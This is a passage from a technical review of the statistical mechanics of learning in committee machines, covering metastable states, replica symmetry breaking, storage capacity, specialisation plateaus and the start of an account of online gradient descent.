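Schwarze and Hertz tested the prediction for T = 1 with Monte Carlo simulations, which change the weights at random in a way that eventually produces the Gibbs distribution. The committee had K = 9 hidden units and N = 75 inputs, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They don't explain how they divided the inputs, since 75 inputs can't be split into nine equal blocks. They slowly enlarged the training set in some simulations and slowly reduced it in others.

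The two error curves formed a loop around the predicted transition; they would have coincided if the student had reached equilibrium at every training set size. As the training set grew, the student stayed in the poor state beyond the point at which perfect generalisation became more probable, and as the set shrank, it kept the teacher's weights below that point. Inside the loop, the same number of examples at the same temperature gave a high or a low error depending on where the student had started. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, is typical of first-order transitions.

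The simulation agreed well with the theory, considering that the theory assumes infinitely many hidden units and the simulated committee had nine. The width of the loop is a less reliable guide to the spinodal, because in such a small network a student can cross the barrier by chance before the poor state has disappeared. It would have more time to do so if the training set changed more slowly.

### Negative entropy at low temperature

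Schwarze and Hertz also drew a phase diagram of temperature against α. In one low-temperature region, the replica-symmetric formula gives the metastable state a negative entropy, so replica symmetry must fail there. They took this as a sign that many different metastable states exist.

Sporre recalculated the region with one step of replica symmetry breaking. In this description, students fall into groups. Students in the same group are nearly identical, while those in different groups have a lower overlap. As the temperature falls, the poor state changes until its entropy reaches zero. Below that temperature, its overlap with the teacher and its generalisation error stay fixed.

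At T = 0 this puts the jump at α = 1.06 and the end of the poor state at 2.79, compared with Schwarze and Hertz's earlier value of 2.58. The symmetry-broken solution has an additional parameter, which measures how often two random students come from different groups. Sporre showed that the stability test has to allow for changes in this parameter. The same correction moved the end of a single unit's poor state from 1.63, the value of Seung and colleagues, to 1.67.

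| Network with binary weights | Temperature | Jump at α | Poor state ends at α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single unit | 0 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| Large tree | 0 | 1.06 | 2.79 |
| Large tree | 1 | 1.98 | 3.56 |
| Single unit | high | 1.70T | 2.08T |
| Large tree | high | 1.48T | 2.67T |

The jump at 1.06 examples per weight is close to the lower limit of one, which follows from counting bits. Before the jump, students predict new labels so badly that each label supplies about 0.94 bits on average, out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.8 for the single unit.

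There is less evidence about committees between these two sizes. Schwarze and Hertz cite an annealed calculation by Mato and Parga (1992), in which the behaviour changes rather smoothly as K increases from one unit to a very large committee. Since both ends of the range have a jump and a metastable state, small committees probably have them too, as the simulation with K = 9 also suggests. But the annealed approximation can misplace transitions, so the calculation is better evidence that the jump exists than of where it occurs.

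The jump also occurs when the student and teacher are somewhat mismatched. Sporre considered teachers with more hidden units than the student, which amounts to adding noise to the sum of votes. The extra units delay the jump but never eliminate it. When the teacher has four times as many hidden units as the student, the jump comes at α ≈ 22. The student then has the right weights in all its own units but still mislabels a third of new inputs.

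Additional inputs harm learning more. If each teacher unit has about 3% more inputs than the matching student unit, the jump disappears and the error approaches its minimum gradually. Flipping a share x of the weights now adds errors only in proportion to x. This is less than x ln(1/x), so the student with all the correct weights is no longer a local maximum.

### What slow cooling can miss

Simulated annealing, a common way to search for good binary weights, starts at a high temperature and lowers it slowly. In a large tree with α = 2, the typical student is in the poor state at high temperature. Near T = 1 the teacher's copy becomes more probable, but the poor state remains metastable down to T = 0. The search therefore ends with a poor student, although the examples determine the teacher from α = 1.06 onwards. With N = 1,000, about 1,060 examples are enough to identify the teacher, but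 the search can stay stuck until there are about 2,790. Slower cooling hardly helps in large networks, because the time needed to escape the poor state grows exponentially with N.

Horner and Bethge (1997), in *Bounds on learning in polynomial time*, describe a similar failure for a single binary unit with random labels. At every α they found a temperature below which the weights cannot explore all available configurations in time proportional to N². Further cooling barely reduced the number of errors, and reaching the full capacity of 0.83 examples per weight took time exponential in N. Random labels do not come from a teacher, so this result supports the general mechanism but not the particular thresholds for the tree.

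Horner and Bethge also studied a tree with K = 3, real-valued weights and random labels, and concluded that error-free learning in polynomial time stops being reliable at α ≈ 1.75. Earlier simulations had put the capacity between 2 and 2.75, but they counted a sample size as learnable if half of the runs succeeded. Horner and Bethge did 1,000 runs with N = 150. When α was below 1.75, the share of unfinished runs fell quickly with training time. When α was above 1.75, it fell only in inverse proportion to training time, or more slowly. The median learning time was still finite there, but the average appeared to be infinite.

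## How the solutions are arranged in weight space

In the tree with K = 3, learning random labels became unreliable at about 1.75 examples per weight, although weights that fit the examples exist well beyond that point. One possible reason is the shape of the solution set, the set of all weights that label every training example correctly. This set is one connected region for a single unit, but for a committee it can break up into separate regions, and a search that starts in the wrong place may not find any of them.

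### Storage capacity

The storage capacity of a network is the largest number of randomly labelled examples per weight that it can typically fit when N is large. Random labels follow no rule, so the capacity measures a network's flexibility and not how well it generalises. Gardner found that the capacity of a single unit with real-valued weights is 2. Each example confines the unit's weight vector to one side of a hyperplane, and the region that satisfies all these constraints is convex. Every point on the straight line between two solutions is therefore also a solution. Horner and Bethge note that simple training rules reach the capacity of such a unit in a time of order N².

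For the tree committee, Barkai and colleagues assumed replica symmetry and obtained a capacity that grows like √K. Engel and colleagues also found this growth in 1992. The growth comes from replacing q with γ in the label part of Gardner's formula, as in the tree's learning curve. As q approaches 1, the label part now grows only like 1/√(1 − q), too slowly to exceed the rest of the formula, which grows like 1/(1 − q). The formula therefore has a finite minimum for every α, as if the capacity were unlimited. Urbanczik shows that the Gaussian approximation used in the formula holds only when α is much smaller than √K, and calculations that keep K finite give a capacity of order √K.

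Both groups knew that this was wrong, because Mitchison and Durbin had proved in 1989 that the capacity cannot grow faster than ln K. One can get such a bound by counting. Each hidden unit has N/K weights, and Schläfli's formula gives the number of ways in which it can divide P inputs. Raising that number to the power K gives the number of combinations of votes that the whole hidden layer can produce. With random labels, any one combination has the right majority on all P examples with probability 2^(−P). The expected number of suitable combinations falls below one, on the exponential scale that matters here, when α exceeds the solution of

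αK ln(αK) − (αK − 1) ln(αK − 1) = α ln 2.

This is 5.4 for K = 3 and 11.6 for K = 100. Since √K eventually exceeds any multiple of ln K, the assumption of replica symmetry must fail well before the capacity is reached.

The analysis is simpler for binary weights, for which Barkai and colleagues concluded that replica symmetry holds all the way to capacity. They found replica-symmetric capacities of 0.92 for a tree with K = 3 and 0.95 for a large tree, compared with 0.83 for a single binary unit. For K = 3 they also checked every possible network at small N, and the result agreed very well with the theory.

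### Internal representations

The hidden units of a committee can fit the same labels in many ways. With K = 3, an example labelled +1 needs at least two positive votes, so the votes can be (+, +, +), (+, +, −), (+, −, +) or (−, +, +). The internal representation of a training set lists the vote of every hidden unit on every example. For odd K, 2^(K−1) of the 2^K possible vote patterns give the correct output for each example, so a training set of P examples has 2^((K−1)P) candidate representations. The network can produce all of them up to α = 2/K, where each hidden unit reaches the capacity of a single unit with N/K inputs. Beyond that, it can produce only some of them.

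Monasson and Zecchina divided the solution set into pieces, one for each internal representation. Within a piece every vote is fixed, so the problem splits into an ordinary single-unit problem for each hidden unit, which makes the piece convex. We still need to know whether neighbouring pieces touch.

In a parity machine, each connected region of solutions is a single piece, meaning a set of solutions that produce the same hidden-unit votes on every training example. This network has the same hidden layer as a committee, but its output is the product of the votes. For K = 3 and the label +1, the possible votes are (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +). Any two of these patterns differ in two places, and changing a single vote always reverses the output. A student moving from one piece to another would therefore have to misclassify an example on the way, or change two votes at exactly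 the same instant.

In a committee, a student can move from (+, +, +) to (+, +, −) without changing the output. If both pieces exist, they share a boundary and so belong to the same connected region. The student may then be able to restore the third vote and change the second, which leads to (+, −, +). A single connected region of a committee's solution set can therefore contain several pieces.

### Counting pieces by size

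Gardner's calculation gives the total volume of the solutions, but not whether it consists of a few large pieces or many small ones. To distinguish these cases, Monasson and Zecchina raised the volume V of each piece to a power r and summed the results. At r = 1, the sum is Gardner's total volume. As r approaches 0, each piece's contribution approaches 1 regardless of its size, so the sum approaches the number of pieces.

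Suppose there are a million pieces of volume 10⁻¹⁰ each and a hundred pieces of volume 10⁻⁴ each. At r = 1 the hundred large pieces contribute 0.01 to the sum and the million small ones only 0.0001, so a random solution almost certainly lies in a large piece. At r = 0 every piece contributes 1, so the small pieces account for nearly the whole sum.

In a large network, the number of pieces with volume e^(Nw) behaves like e^(N c(w)), and the sum behaves like

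Σ V^r ≈ e^(N max [c(w) + rw]),

where the maximum is over w. Each value of r picks out the size at which c(w) has slope −r. If one knows the sum for every r, one can therefore recover the whole curve c(w), which says how many pieces of each size exist.

The calculation needs replicas at two levels. For whole-number r, V^r is the joint volume of r students with the same internal representation, and averaging the logarithm of the sum requires n groups of such students. This gives two overlaps, q* between students in the same piece and q between students in different pieces.

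Each of the two most important entropies is the logarithm of a number of pieces, divided by the number of inputs. The first includes only the dominant pieces, which contain nearly all of the volume. It also measures how much information the internal representation carries about the weights. The second includes all pieces. When it reaches zero, the network should be close to its capacity, because hardly any ways of fitting the examples remain.

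### Broken symmetry with three hidden units

For K = 3, Monasson and Zecchina compared their results with the capacities that earlier authors had obtained with one step of replica symmetry breaking:

| Tree with K = 3, random labels | Committee | Parity machine |
|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetry breaks | α = 1.8 | α = 3.2 |
| Entropy of dominant pieces vanishes (symmetric calculation) | 2.9 | 3.8 |
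| Capacity (one-step calculation) | about 3 | about 5 |
| Entropy of all pieces vanishes (symmetric calculation) | 3.5 | 5.4 |

Below α = 1.8, replica symmetry holds even though the committee's solutions occupy exponentially many pieces. Two random solutions almost never belong to the same piece, so almost all pairs have the same overlap, q. In the parity machine, these pieces are disconnected from one another. Replica symmetry therefore doesn't require the solutions to form one connected region.

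Above 1.8, the pieces form a few large groups, as in the one-step description of the binary tree. Two random solutions belong to different groups with probability m. At m = 0.8, for example, two solutions are in the same group one time in five, as they would be with five groups of equal size. Barkai and colleagues describe the groups in the committee as disjoint regions whose entropies differ by a relative amount of order 1/N. The regions' volumes then differ only by a moderate factor, so several regions contain a sizeable share of the solutions. Their simulations for K = 3 confirmed that the symmetry breaks far below capacity.

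Horner and Bethge's limit of 1.75 for reliable learning in the same network is close to 1.8. This suggests that the break-up of the solution set obstructs the search, though agreement at a single value of K could be a coincidence.

The last row of the table can't be right, because no pieces should exist beyond the capacity. The symmetric calculation overestimates the number of pieces once the pieces form groups. When Monasson and Zecchina allowed for one step of symmetry breaking in the parity machine, the entropy of the dominant pieces vanished near α = 5 instead of 3.8, in agreement with the capacity. They extrapolated this value from results up to about α = 4.1. They also expected the groups to split further as α increases, so that one step would not give the exact answer for small K.

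### The capacity of a large committee

For large K the counts become simple. A parity machine has about K^N/2^P pieces, so each additional example halves their number, and they run out at α = log₂ K. This agrees with the capacity already known from the one-step calculation. For the committee, the number of pieces is about K^N e^(−π²α²N/256), which gives a capacity of

α = (16/π)√(ln K).

This growth stays within Mitchison and Durbin's bound. At K = 100 the formula gives 10.9 examples per weight, slightly below the counting limit of 11.6. This value is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out terms of order ln α in the entropy. At K = 3 it would give 5.3, while the capacity is about 3. The leading-order formulas for the two machines also imply that a committee stores more than a parity machine until K is about 260,000, although the parity machine already has the higher capacity at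 K = 3. The formulas are reliable for how the capacities grow with K, but much less reliable for their values at ordinary sizes.

Both entropies vanish at the same α for large K, as one would expect if the pieces disappear at the capacity. But the calculation assumes replica symmetry, which had earlier led to √K. The assumption works better here because the students are already grouped by internal representation. Urbanczik shows that the resulting equations match those of a one-step calculation of the total volume, with r in place of m, and that m approaches 0 at the capacity just as r does when one counts all the pieces. A replica-symmetric count of the pieces therefore includes the main effect of one-step symmetry breaking.

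Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, tested whether the symmetric count is stable against the two kinds of fluctuation that usually cause instability. Their stability measure is positive when the count is unstable. It is −1/(2K²) for fluctuations inside a piece and about 0.046/K for fluctuations between pieces, so the symmetric count is unstable for every finite K. Both values approach zero as K grows, which is why they call the count marginally stable in the limit.

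The test is weaker than it seems because its measure is a product of two curvatures minus a threshold of 1/K², and the threshold vanishes faster than this difference as K grows. The one-step calculation gives better support because its upper bound on the capacity agrees with the count of pieces to leading order.

### Learning a rule instead of random labels

When a teacher supplies the labels, the piece of the solution space that contains the teacher's weights always remains. The learning curve depends on how many other pieces also remain and how far they are from it.

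In a large parity machine below α = log₂ K, exponentially many pieces of weight space fit the examples. A student from any piece other than the teacher's has zero overlap with the teacher, just as random weights would, so the generalisation error stays at 1/2. At α = log₂ K the last of the other pieces disappear, the student must be in the teacher's piece, and the error drops abruptly to Γ/α, where Γ ≈ 0.62 is the constant for a single unit. The drop occurs at the storage capacity because, up to that point, every set of labels is equally likely to come from a random teacher, which makes the teacher's labels indistinguishable from random ones.

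A large committee's labels are much more predictable. For α well between 1 and K, their entropy per input is about 2 ln α, compared with α ln 2 for random labels. At α = 10 these values are 4.6 and 6.9, so only a tiny fraction of the 2^P possible labellings is likely to come from a teacher. The capacity describes the other labellings, which never appear in the student's training data, so the tree's error curve passes smoothly through α ≈ √(ln K). The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that a network can label in every possible way, also has no visible effect on a committee's typical learning curve. Many worst-case bounds on generalisation use this dimension, and Monasson and Zecchina put it at the same order as the capacity.

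About (K/α)^N pieces still remain on this smooth curve. With K = 100 and α = 10 there are about 10^N, yet a student in a typical piece has an overlap of about 0.993 with the teacher. With more examples, the remaining pieces are closer to the teacher, so the error falls gradually as 2Γ/α.

The number of pieces, (K/α)^N, falls to one at α = K. Monasson and Zecchina argue that beyond this point only the teacher's piece remains and the error should be Γ/α, as it is for a committee of fixed size when α is very large. They left this change at α of order K as a conjecture because their formulas assume that α is much smaller than K.

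The change may come earlier, at α of order √K, because the Gaussian approximation for the sum of votes fails there. On the 2Γ/α curve, each student unit disagrees with its teacher unit on about 3.8/α² of all inputs, so the K units together cast about 3.8K/α² wrong votes per input. This number falls below one at α ≈ 2√K. Beyond that point, an error usually comes from a single wrong vote on an input where the other votes are tied, and the learning problem resembles that of a single unit, whose error is Γ/α. Wrong votes on other inputs don't affect the output, so the examples never rule them out directly, and many pieces can remain permanently. For K = 100, this estimate puts the change near α = 20 rather than 100. No published calculation for α between √K and K appears to settle whether the change comes this early.

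### Permutation symmetry when the units share inputs

In a fully connected committee, swapping the weight vectors of two hidden units turns one solution into another. With few examples, a student can change gradually from the original to the swapped version while still classifying every example correctly. With more examples, there may be no such path, and the solutions then form separate regions that are exact copies of one another. Physicists call this permutation symmetry breaking. The corresponding change in learning from a teacher is called specialisation.

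Comparing two random solutions can reveal the change. If their units can exchange roles freely, unit 1 of the first solution resembles units 1 and 2 of the second equally. Barkai and colleagues predicted that this equality holds for small training sets and fails before the training set reaches the network's capacity. They tested the prediction for K = 3 by moving the weights at random through the solution set, and found good evidence of broken symmetry at around two examples per weight. In both the theory and the simulations, the weights from the same input to two different hidden units were negatively correlated.

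This correlation raises the capacity. In *The Storage Capacity of a Fully-Connected Committee Machine*, Xiong, Kwon and Oh (1997) counted internal representations and found that the number of examples per input grows like K√(ln K). Urbanczik obtained (16/(π − 2))√(ln K) examples per weight, 2.75 times the capacity of the tree. For K = 100, his formula gives about 30 examples per weight, subject to the same caution about leading terms.

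Urbanczik explains the difference by comparing the committee with a single unit whose weight vector is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors. If the hidden units are orthogonal, this single unit gives the same output as the committee on about 80% of random inputs, even when K is large. The committee behaves too much like a single unit, whose capacity is limited. Negative correlations between the weight vectors can make them sum to zero, as in the six-wedge example of the first section, and no single unit then predicts the output of a large committee better than chance. Forcing the weight vectors to be orthogonal reduces the capacity to that of the tree.

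Urbanczik's upper bound from the one-step calculation equals the point where the number of internal representations stops being exponential in N. By definition, that point should be a lower bound. Since the two values coincide exactly at finite K, the symmetric count must be slightly wrong there, although he considers it reasonable to trust the result for large K.

### Smooth hidden units

With smooth hidden units, the capacity per weight stays finite however many units there are. Under replica symmetry, the capacity of a large tree with hidden function g is

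2⟨g′²⟩/Var(g),

where g′ is the slope and both averages are over a standard Gaussian input. A linear unit has slope 1 and variance 1, which gives Gardner's value of 2. Steeper functions allow a higher capacity because a small change in the weights has a larger effect on the output. The sign function is infinitely steep at zero, so the formula diverges.

Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, went beyond this formula and calculated the capacity with full replica symmetry breaking, in which groups of solutions contain smaller groups without end. They approximated the full hierarchy with 100 levels. The capacity is hard to reach numerically, so they tracked the reduced pressure, which measures how fast the volume of solutions shrinks when every label must be satisfied with a safety margin. The inverse of the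 reduced pressure falls linearly to zero at the capacity, so they found the capacity by extrapolating the line to zero. Their table covers two odd functions, tanh and erf, as well as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and Swish, a smoothed ReLU.

| Hidden function (large tree) | Replica symmetry breaks | Capacity, symmetric | Capacity, one step | Capacity, full hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
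| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

One step of symmetry breaking gives a value within about half a percent of the final one. The capacities that Annesi and colleagues call exact rely on the replica method and on an unproven law for the pressure.

For fully connected networks, *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) reports one-step capacities of 3.81 examples per weight for ReLU and 4.19 for erf. Negative correlations again explain why these capacities are higher than those of the tree network. Half of the second-layer weights in the model are −1, and the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its second-layer weight, add up to zero. This cancels the linear part of the hidden function.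 A quadratic function has no linear part, and its symmetric capacity is 4 in both architectures.

ReLU and erf differ more in how permutation symmetry breaks. With ReLU, it breaks gradually, starting at 0.90 examples per weight, less than a quarter of the capacity. With erf, a state with broken symmetry first appears at a spinodal at 3.95 examples per weight, but the symmetric state lasts until 4.14, close to the capacity. The overlap between corresponding units of two solutions then jumps from 0 to 0.59. In both cases, replica symmetry breaks at the same point as permutation symmetry.

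Nishiyama and Ohzeki then trained networks with 10,000 weights on random labels by gradient descent. With ReLU, training began to fail at about 2.5 examples per weight, far below the capacity. With erf, in networks of about 700 inputs and 14 hidden units, it failed at about 3.8, close to the spinodal. They attribute both failures to local minima in the range where symmetry is broken. This explanation fits erf well, but broken symmetry alone doesn't stop gradient descent, since ReLU networks were still trainable at almost three times the sample size at which their symmetry breaks.

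Annesi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a simpler model, a single unit that may misclassify examples by up to a fixed amount. This tolerance makes the solution set non-convex. For some parameter values, the overlaps between typical solutions fill a continuous interval, and for others a gap separates high overlaps from low ones. A variant of approximate message passing provably finds solutions up to capacity when there is no gap. Gradient descent stopped short of capacity whether or not there was a gap. Annesi and colleagues suggest that it moves toward rare, atypical solutions and fails when it can no longer reach them. If so, the arrangement of typical solutions cannot be used to predict where gradient descent will fail.

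## Learning curves when hidden units share their inputs

Unlike the error of a tree, the error of a large fully connected committee with real-valued weights soon falls to about 28%, stays there until there are several examples per weight, and then drops suddenly. Schwarze and Hertz found the general shape of this curve with an annealed calculation in 1992 and corrected it with a replica calculation in 1993. Aubin and colleagues give the most precise values, for a student whose designer knows that the teacher's weights are Gaussian.

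### What a small training set reveals

Part of a hidden unit's vote is a linear function of the input. If h is the unit's weighted sum, scaled to have variance 1, then

sign(h) = √(2/π) h + remainder,

where the remainder is uncorrelated with h. When the committee adds up its K votes, the linear parts combine into one weighted sum, whose weight vector is the total of the teacher's K weight vectors. In a large committee this linear part accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of the sum of votes. The remainders supply the other 36%, and predicting them requires the individual weight vectors.

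While P is much smaller than KN, the student can learn only the total vector, so the specialised overlap q_d stays at zero and only the shared overlap q_a grows. Solving the equations of Aubin and colleagues for this range gives an error of 0.40 at two samples per input and 0.33 at 6.5. From about 13 samples per input onwards, the error is close to

0.280 + 0.36/α.

For K = 100, this formula gives an error of 29% at 36 samples per input and 28% at 765, so making the training set 21 times as large lowers the error by one percentage point. This plateau is the same for binary and real-valued weights, as Schwarze and Hertz noted, because each component of the total vector is a sum of K weights, which is practically continuous even if every weight is +1 or −1.

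### How specialisation sets in

Once P is comparable to KN, the student knows the total vector almost exactly, and q_a + q_d differs from 1 only by an amount of order 1/K. We can therefore put q_a = 1 − q_d into the large-K potential. Divided by K, it becomes a function of q_d alone:

½[q_d + ln(1 − q_d)] + α̃Ψ(γ), with γ = (2/π)(1 − q_d + arcsin q_d).

The tree has the same free entropy except that its γ is (2/π) arcsin q, without the term 1 − q. This term causes the plateau and the jump. In a tree, γ rises in proportion to q when q is small, so even slight alignment of the units improves the predictions. In the fully connected committee, the student has already learned the total vector, and a little specialisation mostly redistributes what it has learned among the hidden units. The linear terms cancel, which leaves arcsin q_d − q_d, or about q_d³/6. At q_d = 0.5, the error is still 27.4%.

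Below α̃ ≈ 7.17 samples per weight, the only maximum of the free entropy is at q_d = 0. At α̃ ≈ 7.17, a specialised maximum appears with q_d ≈ 0.82, but unspecialised students are still far more numerous. At α̃ ≈ 7.65, the two maxima are equally high, and the typical student jumps to q_d ≈ 0.93. The table shows the specialised state from the point where it first appears, with the plateau in the top row for comparison.

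| Samples per weight, α̃ | Specialised overlap, q_d | Gibbs student's error | Error of Bayes-optimal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau, below 7.65 | 0 | 0.280 | 0.206 |
| 7.17 (specialised state appears) | 0.82 | 0.241 | 0.175 |
| 7.65 (transition) | 0.93 | 0.200 | 0.144 |
| 8.5 | 0.97 | 0.169 | 0.121 |
| 10.4 | 0.99 | 0.131 | 0.093 |
| 17.1 | 0.999 | 0.075 | 0.053 |

The error drops suddenly at the transition but remains well above zero. Just after it, each student unit still disagrees with its teacher unit on about 12% of inputs, and the committee errs on 20%. A large tree committee with the same number of samples per weight errs on only 16%.

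With many more examples, the difference between the architectures disappears, and a Gibbs student's error falls as 1.25/α̃ in both. This happens because the two free entropies agree to leading order when the student is close to the teacher. In that regime, the extra term 1 − q_d is much smaller than π/2 − arcsin q_d, which shrinks only as √(1 − q_d).

All these values are for very large K. Small committees can behave differently; for example, with two hidden units and Gaussian weights, specialisation begins continuously.

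### Why the annealed plateau is too low

The annealed calculation of 1992 already produced a plateau, a final decay proportional to 1/α̃, and a specialised state that appears before it becomes the most probable. But the plateau error was 0.206 at every temperature, the same as the error of a single unit with the teacher's total vector.

In the annealed solution, the student committee turns into such a unit. Its hidden units acquire a small common component along the total vector, and their mutual overlaps are of order 1/√K. These overlaps vanish as K grows, but slowly enough that the common component still dominates the vote of a large committee. Urbanczik describes the same effect for hidden units that share part of their weights. In a small committee the individual components still matter. The excess error over 0.206 shrinks only as 1/√(α̃K), so at a temperature of 0.5 and five samples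 per weight the annealed error is about 0.25 for K = 5 and 0.22 for K = 100.

The annealed approximation goes wrong because it weights each student only by its generalisation error. A student with error ε receives the factor

[1 − (1 − e^(−1/T)) ε]^P,

whatever it does on the particular training set. This favours students that resemble the best single unit and overlooks students that fit the training set unusually well but generalise worse. On the plateau there are a great many of these, because the student has far more weights than examples. The total vector alone would mislabel about a fifth of the training inputs, and the student can correct these mistakes by adjusting individual hidden units in ways that don't carry over to new inputs.

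The replica calculation includes such students, which is why its plateau depends on temperature. At T = 0 the typical student fits every training example, including the exceptions, and errs on 28% of new inputs. At a higher temperature it can get some exceptions wrong. Its hidden units then share more of the total direction, and the error on new inputs falls. The replica-symmetric calculation gives a plateau error of about 0.245 at T = 0.5, and the value approaches the annealed 0.206 at very high temperature. Schwarze and Hertz plotted this improvement with increasing noise up to T = 2. So a training procedure that tolerates some mistakes does better on the plateau than one that allows none, although neither specialises.

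### Close and perfect alignment

A finite number of examples per weight never exactly determines a teacher with real-valued weights, so the student's units only approach the corresponding teacher units. When the weights are binary, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher at the transition, and its error drops to zero. As in the binary tree, this copy is a local maximum of the free entropy at any sample size, and the transition occurs when it becomes the global maximum.

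We can locate the transition at T = 0 by counting information. On the plateau the student can partly predict each new label, so a label supplies only about 0.62 bits on average. Each binary weight contains one bit, so it takes 1/0.62 ≈ 1.6 examples per weight to rule out every student except the teacher's copies. The corresponding transition in the large binary tree comes at 1.06 examples per weight, because the tree's labels are harder to predict before the jump and each one supplies more information.

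The annealed approximation gives a much later transition. At T = 0, each example multiplies the annealed weight of the best unspecialised students by 0.794, a reduction of a third of a bit, and the transition comes at three samples per weight. The lower half of this table shows the same comparison at T = 0.5.

| Large fully connected committee | Annealed | Replica-symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau error, T = 0 | 0.206 | 0.280 |
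| Plateau error, T = 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.245 |
| Transition with binary weights, T = 0 | α̃ = 3.0 | α̃ = 1.6 |
| Transition with binary weights, T = 0.5 | α̃ = 3.5 | α̃ = 2.2 |

With real-valued weights, too, the specialised state appears and the transition occurs at smaller sample sizes in Schwarze and Hertz's phase diagram than in the annealed approximation.

An independent annealed calculation for binary weights agrees with this general picture. In *Generalization in a 2-Layer Neural-Network*, Kang, Kwon and colleagues (1993) found a plateau when the number of examples is of order N, and a first-order transition to perfect generalisation when it is of order KN. They reported that their computer simulations agreed well with these results.

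### Simulations that stay on the plateau

The 1992 simulations used binary weights, K = 5, N = 45 and a temperature of 5, which is high enough for the annealed approximation to be reasonable. Only some runs froze into the teacher's weights, so Schwarze and Hertz plotted the average error for all runs alongside the average for the runs that had not frozen. They did not expect close numerical agreement for such a small committee, but regarded the results as support for the qualitative picture.

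Further simulations in 1993 used a lower temperature, T = 0.5, with N = 99 inputs and K = 5 or 15 hidden units, again with binary weights. The predicted transition at 2.2 samples per weight corresponds to about 11 samples per input for K = 5 and 32 for K = 15, or roughly 1,070 and 3,200 examples. The simulated students stayed in the unspecialised state beyond this point, with an error close to the one predicted for that state. They made the transition only at higher temperatures.

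This result is expected if the unspecialised state is metastable, and the good agreement on the plateau suggests that the large-K theory is already useful for five hidden units. The result is weaker evidence for the location of the transition, because the students never jumped. The runs also don't test the values 7.17 and 7.65, which apply to Gaussian weights. Since each run lasted a limited time, the simulations alone can't show whether the students would eventually have escaped the unspecialised state.

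### A poor state that remains metastable

Near q_d = 0, the penalty for specialising lowers the free entropy by q_d²/4, while the improved fit to the labels raises it by only about 0.061 α̃ q_d³. However large α̃ is, the quadratic term is larger than the cubic term when q_d is small enough. A slightly specialised student is therefore less probable than an unspecialised one, and q_d = 0 remains a local maximum for every α̃. This is also true if the hidden units specialise one at a time, because the same comparison applies to each unit separately.

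Schwarze and Hertz concluded in their first paper on the fully connected committee that a random training procedure that starts without specialisation will settle into the poor state, and that for large N it will need an exponentially long time to cross the barrier to the better one. Hertz and Schwarze (1993), in *Generalization in large committee machines*, repeated that the poor states are "metastable for arbitrarily large training sets". These were annealed results, but the replica calculation led to the same conclusion. Aubin and colleagues confirmed it for Gaussian weights by showing that small deviations from q_d = 0 die out when one iterates their equations.

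In the binary tree at T = 1, the poor state disappears at 3.56 samples per weight, so anyone with enough data can avoid it. In a very large fully connected committee, by contrast, more samples per weight make the specialised state increasingly probable but never remove the obstacle to reaching it.

Larger training sets do make the obstacle smaller. At the transition, the free entropy dips by about 0.034 per weight between the two maxima. With K = 10 and N = 1,000, this makes students at the bottom of the dip more than 10¹⁴⁰ times less probable than unspecialised ones. At 50 samples per weight, the dip is only about 0.0003 and the factor is less than 20, which a random search could easily overcome. The exponentially long escape time therefore applies when N grows at a fixed α̃, and a network of moderate size with a very large training set might well escape.

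"Arbitrarily large" also has a limit when K grows, because the free entropy above leaves out terms of relative size 1/K. These terms can matter once α̃ is of order K, meaning that P is of order K²N. Aubin and colleagues showed that the unspecialised state is stable when P is much smaller than K²N, but left the calculation for larger training sets to later work.

Other hidden units can change the comparison between the square and the cube. The cube arises because the sign function is odd, so the next contribution after its linear part is cubic. ReLU also has a quadratic part, which contributes a term proportional to α̃q_d² that can outweigh the penalty at a finite α̃. Consistent with this, Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, found that specialisation begins continuously in a soft committee with ReLU units.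 But the hidden function alone doesn't determine whether the transition is continuous. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, found that the ReLU transition becomes discontinuous at low temperature.

The number of outputs also matters. In a second paper from 1993, *Generalization in 2-Layer Neural Networks*, Kang, Oh and colleagues gave the network several output units. With far fewer outputs than hidden units, the network remained trapped at a constant error, but when the two numbers were comparable, this metastable state disappeared. This is probably because several outputs can combine the hidden units in different ways, so swapping two hidden units can change the outputs. A single majority vote treats all hidden units alike, and the student has to break this symmetry using the examples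 alone.

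## Smooth hidden units and training by gradient descent

The students that stayed unspecialised in Schwarze and Hertz's simulations changed their weights at random. Practical training uses gradient descent, which needs smooth hidden units, and in 1993 Schwarze and Hertz tested whether it also leaves students unspecialised. They trained a soft committee with tanh units, N = 45 and K = 3, on the outputs of another such network. Each run made 1,000 passes through the training set using backpropagation, which calculates how the error depends on each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

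The average error over 50 runs, with different teachers and training sets, first levelled off above zero, then fell smoothly to zero as the training set grew to about nine examples per weight. The fall was smooth because the average combined runs that ended close to the teacher with runs that stayed trapped in the unspecialised state. When the average was halfway down the slope, about half of the runs had failed.

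Schwarze and Hertz had no theory for this experiment, because backpropagation does not necessarily produce a Gibbs distribution. Two years later, physicists could directly calculate how training would progress if the student used each example only once.

### Equations for a stream of examples

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, considered a student whose output is Σₖ g(hₖ), where hₖ = wₖ·x/√N and g(h) = erf(h/√2). This function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, much like tanh. The error is half the squared difference between the outputs of student and teacher. After each example, the student changes its weights by

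wₖ → wₖ + (η/√N) δₖ x,  δₖ = g′(hₖ) [Σₗ g(h*ₗ) − Σⱼ g(hⱼ)],

where η is the learning rate and h*ₗ is the weighted sum in the teacher's l-th unit. The square bracket is the amount by which the student's output falls short.

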